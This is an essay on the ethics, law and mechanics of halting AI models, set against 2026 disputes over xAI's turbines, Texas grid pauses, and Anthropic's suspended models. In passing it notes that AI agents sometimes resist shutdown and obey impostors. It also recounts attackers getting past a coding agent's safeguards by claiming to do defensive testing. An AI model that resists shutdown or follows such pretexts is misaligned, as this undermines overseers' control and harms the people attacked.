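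The test can even give contradictory results. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass, because the change alters what people own and therefore what they would pay. A similar problem arises because people often demand more to give up a thing than they would have paid to get it. Suppose users would pay $15 each for the system before trying it, but would want $50 each to give it up. A regulator applying the test would refuse a permit before release, when the gains are $15 million, but would refuse to halt the system after release, when they are $50 million.

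### Harms that benefits to others may not buy

The opposing view is that some harms to a few people are wrong however much others gain. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding up everyone's gains and losses treats society as if it were one person. A person may sensibly accept pain today for a larger benefit next year, because they get both. When one group suffers so that another can benefit, nobody repays the people who suffered.

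In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a worker named Jones who is receiving painful electric shocks after an accident in a television transmitter room. Rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks they should free him, however large the audience. He compares Jones's pain with each viewer's disappointment separately, and no viewer has as serious a complaint. By the same method, one person's loss of $20,000 outweighs a gain of $50 each for a billion people who benefit from the system.

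This is more persuasive for some losses than for others. If the thousand people each lose $20,000 in business, a cheque repairs the damage. But the $20,000 could also be the value officials put on a risk of death. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million or more. At $10 million, a 1-in-500 chance of dying counts as $20,000, and if a thousand people run that risk, two will die on average. The sum is the same in both cases, but few people would find the two losses equally acceptable.

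A rule against trading serious harm for small benefits would, if applied strictly, forbid nearly everything, even football matches, since some fans die in car crashes on the way to them. Its defenders usually reply that people may impose small risks on one another when they all share the risk and the benefit. That justifies ordinary road traffic, but not a system whose dangers all fall on a thousand people who get nothing from it.

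### May refuse, must be paid, or has no claim

Officials who want to protect the thousand people must also decide what kind of protection to give them. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed set out the options in a 1972 article, *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must first agree a price with its holder, who may refuse. Under a liability rule, others may override the right if they pay what a court or official decides it is worth. If the losers have no right, the winners owe them nothing.

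| Position of the losers | Does the system go ahead? | Each winner | Each loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| May refuse | Only if all 1,000 accept a price | Up to $30 better off | Up to $30,000 better off, if they share equally |
| Must be paid | Yes | $30 better off | No worse off, if the valuation is right |
| No claim | Yes | $50 better off | $20,000 worse off |

If bargaining took no time or effort, the system would go ahead in all three cases. The winners could afford to buy the losers' consent, and the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give the system up. The rule would determine only who ended up with the money. In practice, bargaining with a thousand people is slow, and any of them can hold out for more. If 999 accept $20,000, the last one can demand up to about $30 million before the deal is no longer worthwhile. A right to refuse can therefore block a net-beneficial project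 even when every loser would accept a reasonable price.

A liability rule prevents this but depends on the court valuing the loss accurately. If the court put the loss at $12,000, each loser would be $8,000 worse off without having agreed to it. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), neighbours of a cement plant near Albany sued over dirt, smoke and vibration. New York's highest court let the plant keep running if the company paid them permanent damages, which the trial court had put at $185,000. The plant had cost more than $45 million. A dissenting judge complained that the court was licensing a continuing wrong.

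Calabresi and Melamed also described a rule under which the losers can stop an activity but must pay to do so. Arizona's highest court applied a similar rule in 1972 when it ordered a cattle feedlot to move away from a new retirement town and made the town's developer cover the cost. In the example, the thousand people would have to pay $50,000 each to avoid losing $20,000, so they would let the system run.

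### The suit over xAI's gas turbines

In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI over a power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. The plant supplies Colossus 2, a data centre just across the state line in Memphis that runs the company's chatbot, Grok.

The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that xAI installed 27 gas turbines between August and December 2025 without a required Clean Air Act permit. New sources of pollution need this permit if they could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, and the turbines could allegedly emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which form smog and contribute to asthma. Black people make up a much larger share of the area's population than of the country's. The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the NAACP.

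The complaint describes several members who live nearby. A nurse less than a mile away wears earplugs to sleep through the noise. A couple five and a half miles away spend less time in their garden and invite relatives over less often, because one of them has been in hospital with breathing problems. These are mostly fears and changed habits, not illnesses that the plant has caused. Air pollution raises the rate of disease in a population, so a person with asthma can rarely prove that a particular plant caused it.

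The site has since grown to 69 turbines, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The state's environmental regulator maintains that the turbines comply with its rules. It had told xAI that they needed no air permits because they were mounted on trailers, which made them temporary and mobile.

On 15 June the federal government asked to join the case and have it dismissed. The Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who calls Grok's availability "a matter of paramount national security". He says a government version of the model helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the conflict with Iran. Mississippi's government warned that a shutdown would seriously disrupt the state's economy. In 2025 xAI had claimed hundreds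 of jobs and millions of dollars in local taxes from its first Memphis data centre, according to an Associated Press report quoted in NewsOne's *NAACP Says It Will Sue Elon Musk's AI Company*.

These claims do not provide the figures required for the Kaldor-Hicks test. Analysts would have to estimate how much illness the tons of pollution would cause, and the number of targets struck does not measure what the military would lose by using another supplier. The official said Grok was one of four commercial models able to support national security work, although he said the government version had features that no other frontier model offered.

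The Justice Department argued that the executive has the final say over enforcing federal law, so it can end a private suit without a court reviewing its reasons. It did not ask the judge to weigh the benefits. On that view, the neighbours would have no claim whenever the government objected. According to *Rational Security*, a Lawfare podcast (Anderson, Frazier and colleagues, 2026), the department had never before intervened to end a citizen suit against a private company.

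Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case on 19 October but refused to let it dismiss the suit. She wrote that Congress meant people to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the Act. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* adds that she did not consider the national security concerns relevant. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that by 24 October the department had filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it could end the suit.

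On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss and ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports that she had not yet decided whether to stop the turbines while the case continued, or whether xAI broke the law. On 30 November the government asked her to let it appeal (Setty, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, 2026). The developers of two data centres in San Antonio have made a similar constitutional argument against environmental groups (Mehta, *Data Center Cos. Challenge Constitutionality Of Citizen Suits*, 2026).

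Even if the NAACP wins, xAI can run the turbines over the neighbours' objections under the Clean Air Act once it has a permit and has installed the best available pollution controls. The Act doesn't compensate the neighbours either. The NAACP wants penalties of $124,426 a day, or about $45 million a year, but the money would go to the US Treasury. Residents have filed a separate proposed class action over noise and lower home values, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*, and that kind of claim can lead to payments to residents.

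The two sides may be closer than the litigation suggests. The NAACP's president, Derrick Johnson, said in December that he supports expanding AI infrastructure, though not at residents' expense, according to REVOLT's *NAACP considers suing AI companies over environmental harm to Black communities*. In August xAI said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year (Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026)). So much of the dispute is about whether the neighbours or the company should bear the burden of that wait.

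The suit targets a power plant, so a victory would not halt Grok. xAI could lawfully run the model if it had enough electricity from another source or enough capacity in another data centre.

### Texas puts its residents first

Texas restricted AI infrastructure on a much larger scale. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until they had audited the projects, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Large customers had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and about 90 percent of the requests came from data centres. Abbott concluded in his letter that "Texans must come first", as quoted in POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). By mid-August the state expected to audit up to 300 projects, according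 to Cobler's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026).

Earlier in the summer Abbott had asked for something closer to a liability rule. He told regulators to make data centres pay for the electrical equipment they needed and to ensure that their arrival lowered residents' bills. The August order let the state refuse new connections altogether, at least for a time. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) warned lenders that nobody knew how long the audits would take. Under draft rules, a large project that withdrew would recover only 20 percent of its remaining deposit, and the rest would benefit electricity customers.

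The pause may also shift the burden to people the order does not mention, because it did not cover data centres that generate all their own power on site. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* points out that developers could avoid the pause by installing gas generators, which they were building near rural communities. City residents would have a more reliable grid, but rural residents might end up living near gas generators, as people in Southaven do. The order did not affect any AI model, because it applied only to new connections.

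### Attackers, defenders and people in between

Halting a model takes it away from everyone who uses it well and from anyone who might misuse it. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in June, security teams lost tools for finding flaws in their own software. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence.

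In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that a model could attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network for about £65.

It is hard to estimate how much defenders lose in a short halt. Most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and an organisation can fix those without a frontier model. They add that models may be finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. A team with a long backlog of known flaws could spend an 18-day halt working through it, but a team that relied on the model to write the repairs would lose much more.

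Defenders and possible victims overlap far more than xAI's users and its neighbours do. A bank that protects itself with a model can also be attacked by someone using the same model, so it gets both the benefit and the risk. A small clinic that cannot afford the model, or the staff to use it, gets mostly the risk. If officials keep a model available to help defenders, they need to know whether any of the protection reaches the clinic.

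### Users abroad

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that in June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models for the sake of American security, without warning or contractual remedy. Two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, so nearly everyone else depends on decisions made in Washington or Beijing. Kohli (2026) makes the same complaint on behalf of Indian startups in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, and wants countries to train, host and govern their own models.

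Officials must decide whom to count before they can apply the Kaldor-Hicks test here. Suppose a halt prevents $100 million of harm at home, costs domestic users $40 million and costs foreign users $200 million. The halt passes by $60 million if officials count only their own residents and fails by $140 million if they count everyone. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the US government has traditionally told agencies to concentrate on domestic effects.

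A government owes more to its own people than to foreigners, and few would expect it to leave them exposed to a serious attack so that foreign companies could keep a convenient tool. Cutting off an ally's hospitals for a modest gain at home is harder to defend. Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of countries can train frontier models at the leaders' pace, so they recommend negotiated guarantees of access, among other measures. A guarantee would give foreign users a claim they now lack, though a government in a hurry might break it.

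### Vulnerable and dependent chatbot users

Halting a chatbot can hurt the same people it protects. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not show whether the chatbot helped or harmed them.

Several families have sued chatbot companies over a relative's suicide. But when Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 30 credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. The survey relied on the students' own accounts and had no comparison group. Restrictions can also harm users. Soon after Italy's order against Replika in 2023, the company removed erotic role play, and Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users wrote about the change as if they had lost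 a partner.

If a chatbot comforts a hundred lonely adults and encourages one teenager to harm himself, someone who adds up the benefits and harms could decide to keep it running. Someone who follows Scanlon would compare the teenager's loss with one adult's loneliness and want the chatbot stopped. Both could accept an order that kept teenagers off the service, provided the age checks worked.

### Who can speak for each group

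| Group | Who can speak for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of a power plant | The neighbours, through a citizen suit | The government claims a right to end the suit |
| Users who lose a model | Its developer, or a customer that sues | The developer has its own interests |
| Users abroad | Their governments and larger companies | They have no vote where officials decide |
| Possible victims of an attack | A security agency | Nobody can check secret evidence |
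| Vulnerable chatbot users | Families and state attorneys general | They often learn of the danger after the harm |

In June Anthropic negotiated for itself, and Legion sued over its own business. Neither had any reason to speak for a hospital in Canada, or for people an attacker might harm if the models became available again.

Texas's Office of Public Utility Counsel represents households and small businesses when regulators set electricity rates, because few of them could afford to take part on their own. An AI law could create a similar advocate for a system's users and require officials to hear from it before renewing an emergency halt. People the system might harm would also need an advocate, since the agency that ordered the halt may want to end it for diplomatic or commercial reasons.

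### Named victims and statistical ones

People tend to do more for a victim they can picture than for people described only by statistics. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public would send money to save a sick girl but hardly notice if more patients died because hospitals deteriorated without a tax. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave about twice as much to one named child as to a cause described with statistics. A larger replication by Maximilian Maier and colleagues did not find the effect, so it may be weaker than commonly believed.

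The bias can favour either side of a halt decision. In June, Legion was the named loser, and nobody could identify a company that the halt had saved from attack. After a deadly attack, people would know the victims by name and the users who stood to lose the model only as a number.

A reasonable argument supports favouring some identified people. Suppose one person faces certain death and a thousand others each face a 1-in-500 risk. On average two of the thousand would die, but the one person has far more at stake than any one of them. Someone who compares people's complaints one by one, without adding them together, would save that person. This argument depends on how concentrated the risk is. If officials know that two people in a town will die but not which two, the deaths are just as bad as if officials knew who would die.

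### When payment or a narrower order is enough

Compensation settles the conflict when the losses are financial, officials can identify the people who bore them, and somebody has the money and the duty to pay. It could make up for a startup's lost working days but not for a death. Governments rarely pay for the losses that safety orders cause, partly because officials might hesitate to issue orders they had to pay for. They do pay poultry farmers for flocks destroyed to contain bird flu, which encourages farmers to report outbreaks early. The same reasoning could support paying a model's customers when they did nothing wrong and the halt protects the whole public. It would be harder to justify paying a developer whose weak safeguards created the danger.

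A narrower order works when officials can separate the dangerous use from the useful one. The Commerce Department tried this by letting listed organisations use Mythos 5 first, and California tried it by allowing Cruise to keep testing with safety drivers. In Southaven, a judge could let xAI run fewer turbines, or only those with better pollution controls, until the permitted plant was ready.

Narrow orders also leave some groups worse off. A list of approved defenders will favour large organisations that officials already know, and small clinics will probably not be on it. Some abilities cannot be limited to defenders, because a defender looking for a flaw may type exactly the same request as an attacker. If the developer cannot verify who is asking, officials must leave the model available to both or to neither.

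## Whether a halt order can stop a model

A halt order binds whoever receives it, but the recipient may control only part of what officials want to stop. In June 2026, Anthropic received such an order in a letter from the Commerce Department. The company could cut off all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did so within five hours of the letter. Halting another model might require sending orders to several companies at once, or to people nobody can identify.

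### From the developer to the holder of a copy

The developer of a hosted model can shut it off for all users or close a single account. Businesses that used Fable 5 through the major cloud platforms lost access at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that this happened because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier.

Stopping the model does not undo what it has already caused. An AI agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that carries out the model's instructions, and the program may still be working through earlier instructions after the model stops. Nobody can unsend the emails the program has sent, and reversing its payments may take days.

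A cloud company can shut down the servers that run a model or those that run a customer's agent, but different companies often own the two sets of servers. If a company shuts down the agent's servers, the customer can restart the agent on another company's machines. Cutting the electricity is even cruder, because it may destroy the logs that investigators need. None of the forty instruments Perez surveyed covers the servers, the chips or the power supply.

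App stores can remove a chatbot, and since July 2026 China has required them to remove human-like chatbots that break its rules on such apps. People who already installed the app can usually keep using it, as they did with DeepSeek in South Korea. Internet providers can block a service, but users can often get around this with software that hides their location.

A business that has built a model into its product can switch off one feature while the rest keeps working. It can also cancel the passwords and digital keys its AI agent uses, which works even if the agent resists shutdown, as agents sometimes do. Agents can also follow orders from the wrong person. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied its owner's display name.

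From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require a business to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system is dangerous, but the business cannot stop others from using it. If the business has substantially modified the system or put its own name on it, the Act treats the business as the provider. The duty to withdraw the system can then pass to the business even if it does not control the underlying model.

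The speeds in this comparison are rough estimates, apart from the developer's, which rests on the June case:

| Who acts | What they can switch off | Speed | Effect once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The hosted model or one account | Hours | Ends only its own service and downloads |
| Cloud company | Servers running a model or an agent | Hours | Ends only the copies it hosts |
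| App store or internet provider | New downloads or access to a service | Hours to days | Closes one route to the model |
| Business using the model | A feature, or an agent's passwords | Minutes to hours | Changes only its own product |
| Holder of a copy | That copy | Minutes, once found and willing | Leaves every other copy running |

Voluntary cooperation may not be enough when several companies have to act together. Antivirus firms, internet providers and the registries that manage web addresses formed a group to respond to the Conficker worm, a malicious program that began spreading in 2008. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because members would have quit.

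### Why nobody can recall published weights

A halt order is hard to enforce once a developer has published a model's weights. A car recall works because the manufacturer knows roughly how many cars it sold, and owners have a reason to bring them in. The developer of a published model may know how many times people downloaded the weights, but not how many copies they made afterwards. Each copy is complete and runs without contacting the developer. The holders may live in countries where the order has no force, and those who want the model for an attack will ignore it.

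The United States had a similar experience with encryption in the 1990s, when it classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Academic papers and open-source software spread the methods anyway, and the government had removed most of the controls by 2000. Model weights are harder to reproduce from a published paper than an encryption program is, but they are just as easy to copy.

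Authorities can still make a published model less convenient to use. They can order websites to stop distributing it, although Perez found no instrument aimed at sites that distribute models. They can also forbid its use in government systems or commercial products, and prosecute people who use it to commit crimes.

Governments can also order cloud companies to stop running a model, which has more effect on the largest models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than a home computer has, so most people would have to use a hosting company. Criminal groups and foreign governments could rent or buy the machines, so the restriction would mainly stop casual users.

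Courts sometimes limit the spread of material that is already public. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court kept an injunction against a newspaper in a privacy case, even though the story had appeared abroad and online, because further publication would cause more distress. Limiting the spread of a dangerous model's weights could likewise reduce the number of attackers who have them, but the benefit is smaller than in a privacy case because a capable attacker needs only one copy.

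In July, after reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, a group representing 179 founders and companies asked it not to restrict American companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines in the same way as services operated by foreign companies. A foreign-operated service can collect data or change without warning, and running the weights locally avoids those problems. The distinction makes sense for spying and dependence on foreign suppliers. It does not help with a model whose capabilities are dangerous, because anyone who has the weights can remove its safeguards through further training.

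### How far open models lag behind

A halt on a closed model achieves less if attackers can get the same abilities from an open one. The British and American government testing institutes compared Kimi K3's hacking abilities with those of leading closed models in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws through which the model could run any code it chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
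| Average progress in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the public versions would probably have done worse. Kimi K3's overall cyber score was based on a single benchmark. Developers of both open and closed models have released newer ones since. The gap may also be different for other dangers, such as biological weapons.

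In July, then, halting every leading closed model would have denied attackers some capabilities that Kimi K3 lacked, mainly turning difficult flaws into working attacks. It would have done less to protect a weakly defended company, because Kimi K3 could sometimes complete an attack on one by itself. Halting only one closed model would have achieved even less, unless that model was clearly better than its closed rivals.

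The lag between closed and open models also limits how long a halt can be useful. If open models will match a closed one in six months, a halt can keep its abilities from attackers for at most six months. Defenders could use that time to repair flaws. Once the open models catch up, keeping the closed one off the market may push users towards models with weaker safeguards.

Matching an existing model gets cheaper over time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer would need an eighth as much after two years, so more organisations could afford to build an equivalent model and publish it.

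### Why orders reach too many people

A provider sees an account, a payment method, an internet address and the text of a request. None of these reliably shows a user's nationality, which is why the June order on foreigners also cut off Americans. When the request comes through another company's product, the provider may see only that company's account. Customers would then have to separate users by nationality themselves, and the law firm Steptoe warned that global firms might have to base staff access to a tool on citizenship instead of role.

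A user's purpose is no easier to check. The group behind the 2025 spying campaign that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state told the company's coding agent that the work was defensive security testing. An order that allowed only defensive work would have let these attackers through and stopped honest users who described their purpose badly.

Penalties make companies more cautious. Suppose a service has ten million foreign users and its identity check catches 99.9 percent of them. The service would still serve 10,000 people illegally. If serving them could bring criminal charges, while refusing lawful customers costs only revenue, the company will probably shut everyone out. Officials could reduce this effect by promising not to punish a company for occasional errors if its checks meet a published standard.

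Restricting access by the risk of each request is better in principle than restricting it by users' nationality, since officials care more about dangerous uses. But somebody has to judge that risk within seconds, and every method of doing so makes mistakes.

### What narrower orders cost harmless users

Suppose users send a model a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. These invented figures compare what different measures would stop, assuming that attackers do not adapt:

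| Measure | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt | 100 | 999,900 |
| Access only for vetted customers, who make 5% of harmless requests | 99 | About 950,000 |
| Filter that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones | 99 | About 10,000 |
| Filter that catches 90% and wrongly blocks 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 |

The stricter filter refuses far fewer harmless requests than a halt, but about 99 of every 100 requests it blocks are harmless, because harmful requests are rare. The looser filter blocks 9,000 fewer harmless requests but lets through nine more harmful ones, so the choice between the filters depends on how much harm those nine could do.

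Developers can improve a filter after release. Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology filter with advice from outside experts, then retrained it. The company says the filter now blocks many fewer harmless requests than at launch and still generally catches dangerous ones. An order that locked in the filter's exact settings would have prevented this improvement. A better order would specify what the filter must catch and require the company to report its false alarms.

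Users also need to know when a filter has acted. A researcher who doesn't know that a filter has weakened an answer may blame the model or trust a bad result. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 at first limited some requests about building frontier models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03 percent of traffic, and later apologised and made the limits visible.

Filters can also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study bypasses. Some hospitals and law firms may be unable to accept this, which has the same effect for them as a refusal.

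A usage limit caps how much each customer can use a model, and developers can impose one quickly. When Fable 5 returned in July, users could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it for the first week, according to Search Engine Journal (2026). The reasons for that limit were apparently commercial. A cap would hinder an attacker who needs thousands of attempts, at least until the attacker opened more accounts, but it wouldn't stop one who needs a single good answer. It would also restrict heavy users, including security teams that scan large amounts of code.

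Limiting access to vetted users suits abilities that few people need. For a general model, it is close to a full halt, because most of the public loses access. Vetting also takes time, and someone with a stolen password can bypass it.

Returning to an earlier version leaves users with a working model, though a weaker one. In June, Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could switch to them. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consider requiring a move to an earlier version or a backup, among other measures. But a company may have adapted its software to the newer model, and the older one may bring back faults that the newer one fixed.

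An order can also apply to one person's conversation. California's PAUSE Act, which did not become law, would have stopped a companion chatbot from replying to a user who showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, until a human moderator reviewed the conversation. Other users could have kept using the chatbot, but the person in distress might have had to wait alone for the review.

Narrow orders leave the company more room to comply in name only. A US court ordered Apple to let app makers link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and put a warning screen in front of customers. The court held Apple in contempt in 2025, and an appeals court largely upheld the ruling. The Supreme Court has since agreed to consider whether a company can be in contempt for breaking only the spirit of an order. An order to install "adequate" filters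 could lead to the same kind of dispute, and someone would have to keep testing the filters.

### Checking that a company has deleted a model

A regulator can check that a company has withdrawn a model from the public by sending the model a request. To find out whether the company still uses the model internally, the regulator has to inspect the company. Proving that no copy survives is even harder, because an idle copy on a backup drive or an employee's computer does nothing that an outsider would notice.

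The company could also keep the model's abilities under another name. It could train the model further, which changes the weights, so an inspector comparing files may not recognise the new version as a descendant of the original. It could also use the original model's answers to train a different model, then delete the original.

The FTC relied on Everalbum's word that it had deleted its models. The company had 90 days to delete them and had to confirm the deletion in a written statement under penalty of perjury. Rite Aid had 45 days and a similar duty. A sworn statement gives executives a strong reason to tell the truth, and an employee who knows the statement is false can expose it. But it does not help if the company has forgotten a copy. Inspectors could examine storage records and backups, which would catch careless companies more reliably than dishonest ones.

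Deletion also destroys evidence and prevents the model from being restored if the halt is later found wrongful, so it suits a final order better than an emergency one.

New chips might eventually make verification easier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks how people use the chip. The second processor could encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips could run them. It could also require a licence and make the chip refuse certain work once the licence expired. A regulator could then stop a model by declining to renew its licence, without having to find every copy.

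The design is still a proposal, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security. It could protect only weights that never leave the approved chips unencrypted. People who already hold a published model could keep running it on older hardware. Whoever controlled the licences would also have the power to switch off everyone else's computers.

### Hospitals, firms and public bodies that depend on a model

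Some businesses lost access to Fable 5 in the middle of a task. Woodward and Rogoyski note that existing plans for supplier problems did not cover this, because Anthropic's systems had not failed and the company could not lawfully restore access.

Stopping a model abruptly can be dangerous. If a hospital's agent cancels a patient's old prescription and is stopped before it orders the new one, the patient may get neither. Similarly, cutting the power to a chemical plant can leave a reaction running out of control. When a court orders a dangerous operation to stop, American workplace law lets staff stay behind to shut it down safely.

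In a staged shutdown of an AI system, the operator could begin by refusing new tasks. It would then finish the tasks under way or hand them to a person, cancel any actions the agent had scheduled, and save the records before turning off the model. This might take an hour for an office assistant and a day for a hospital. If an attack is already in progress, officials may have to order an abrupt stop and accept the damage it causes.

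Advance notice of a halt gives organisations time to prepare, but attackers also learn how long they have left. Officials could cut off the public and suspicious accounts immediately while giving hospitals and utilities another three days. That would work only if officials already had a list of those customers and the danger did not come from their accounts.

Organisations can prepare before an order comes. A backup model from another American company protects against an order aimed at one developer, but not against one that covers the whole industry. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest keeping lawfully obtained open weights and the machines to run them. They estimate that such a system for a government's sensitive work would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. An open model may be weaker, but it can already do much routine security work, such as sorting alerts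 and reviewing code.

Some services also need a way to work without AI. American rules require hospitals, banks and power companies to plan for emergencies, but Perez finds none that requires them to be able to operate without AI. He wants the law to require a minimum service, which would differ by sector and might mean sorting emergency patients by urgency or authorising payments.

Suppose a clinic uses a model to sort 2,000 patient messages a day, of which 300 are urgent, and staff can read only 500. Without the model, staff would have enough time to answer the urgent messages but no quick way to find them. Asking patients to mark urgent messages would help, and the clinic could test that by switching the model off for an afternoon.
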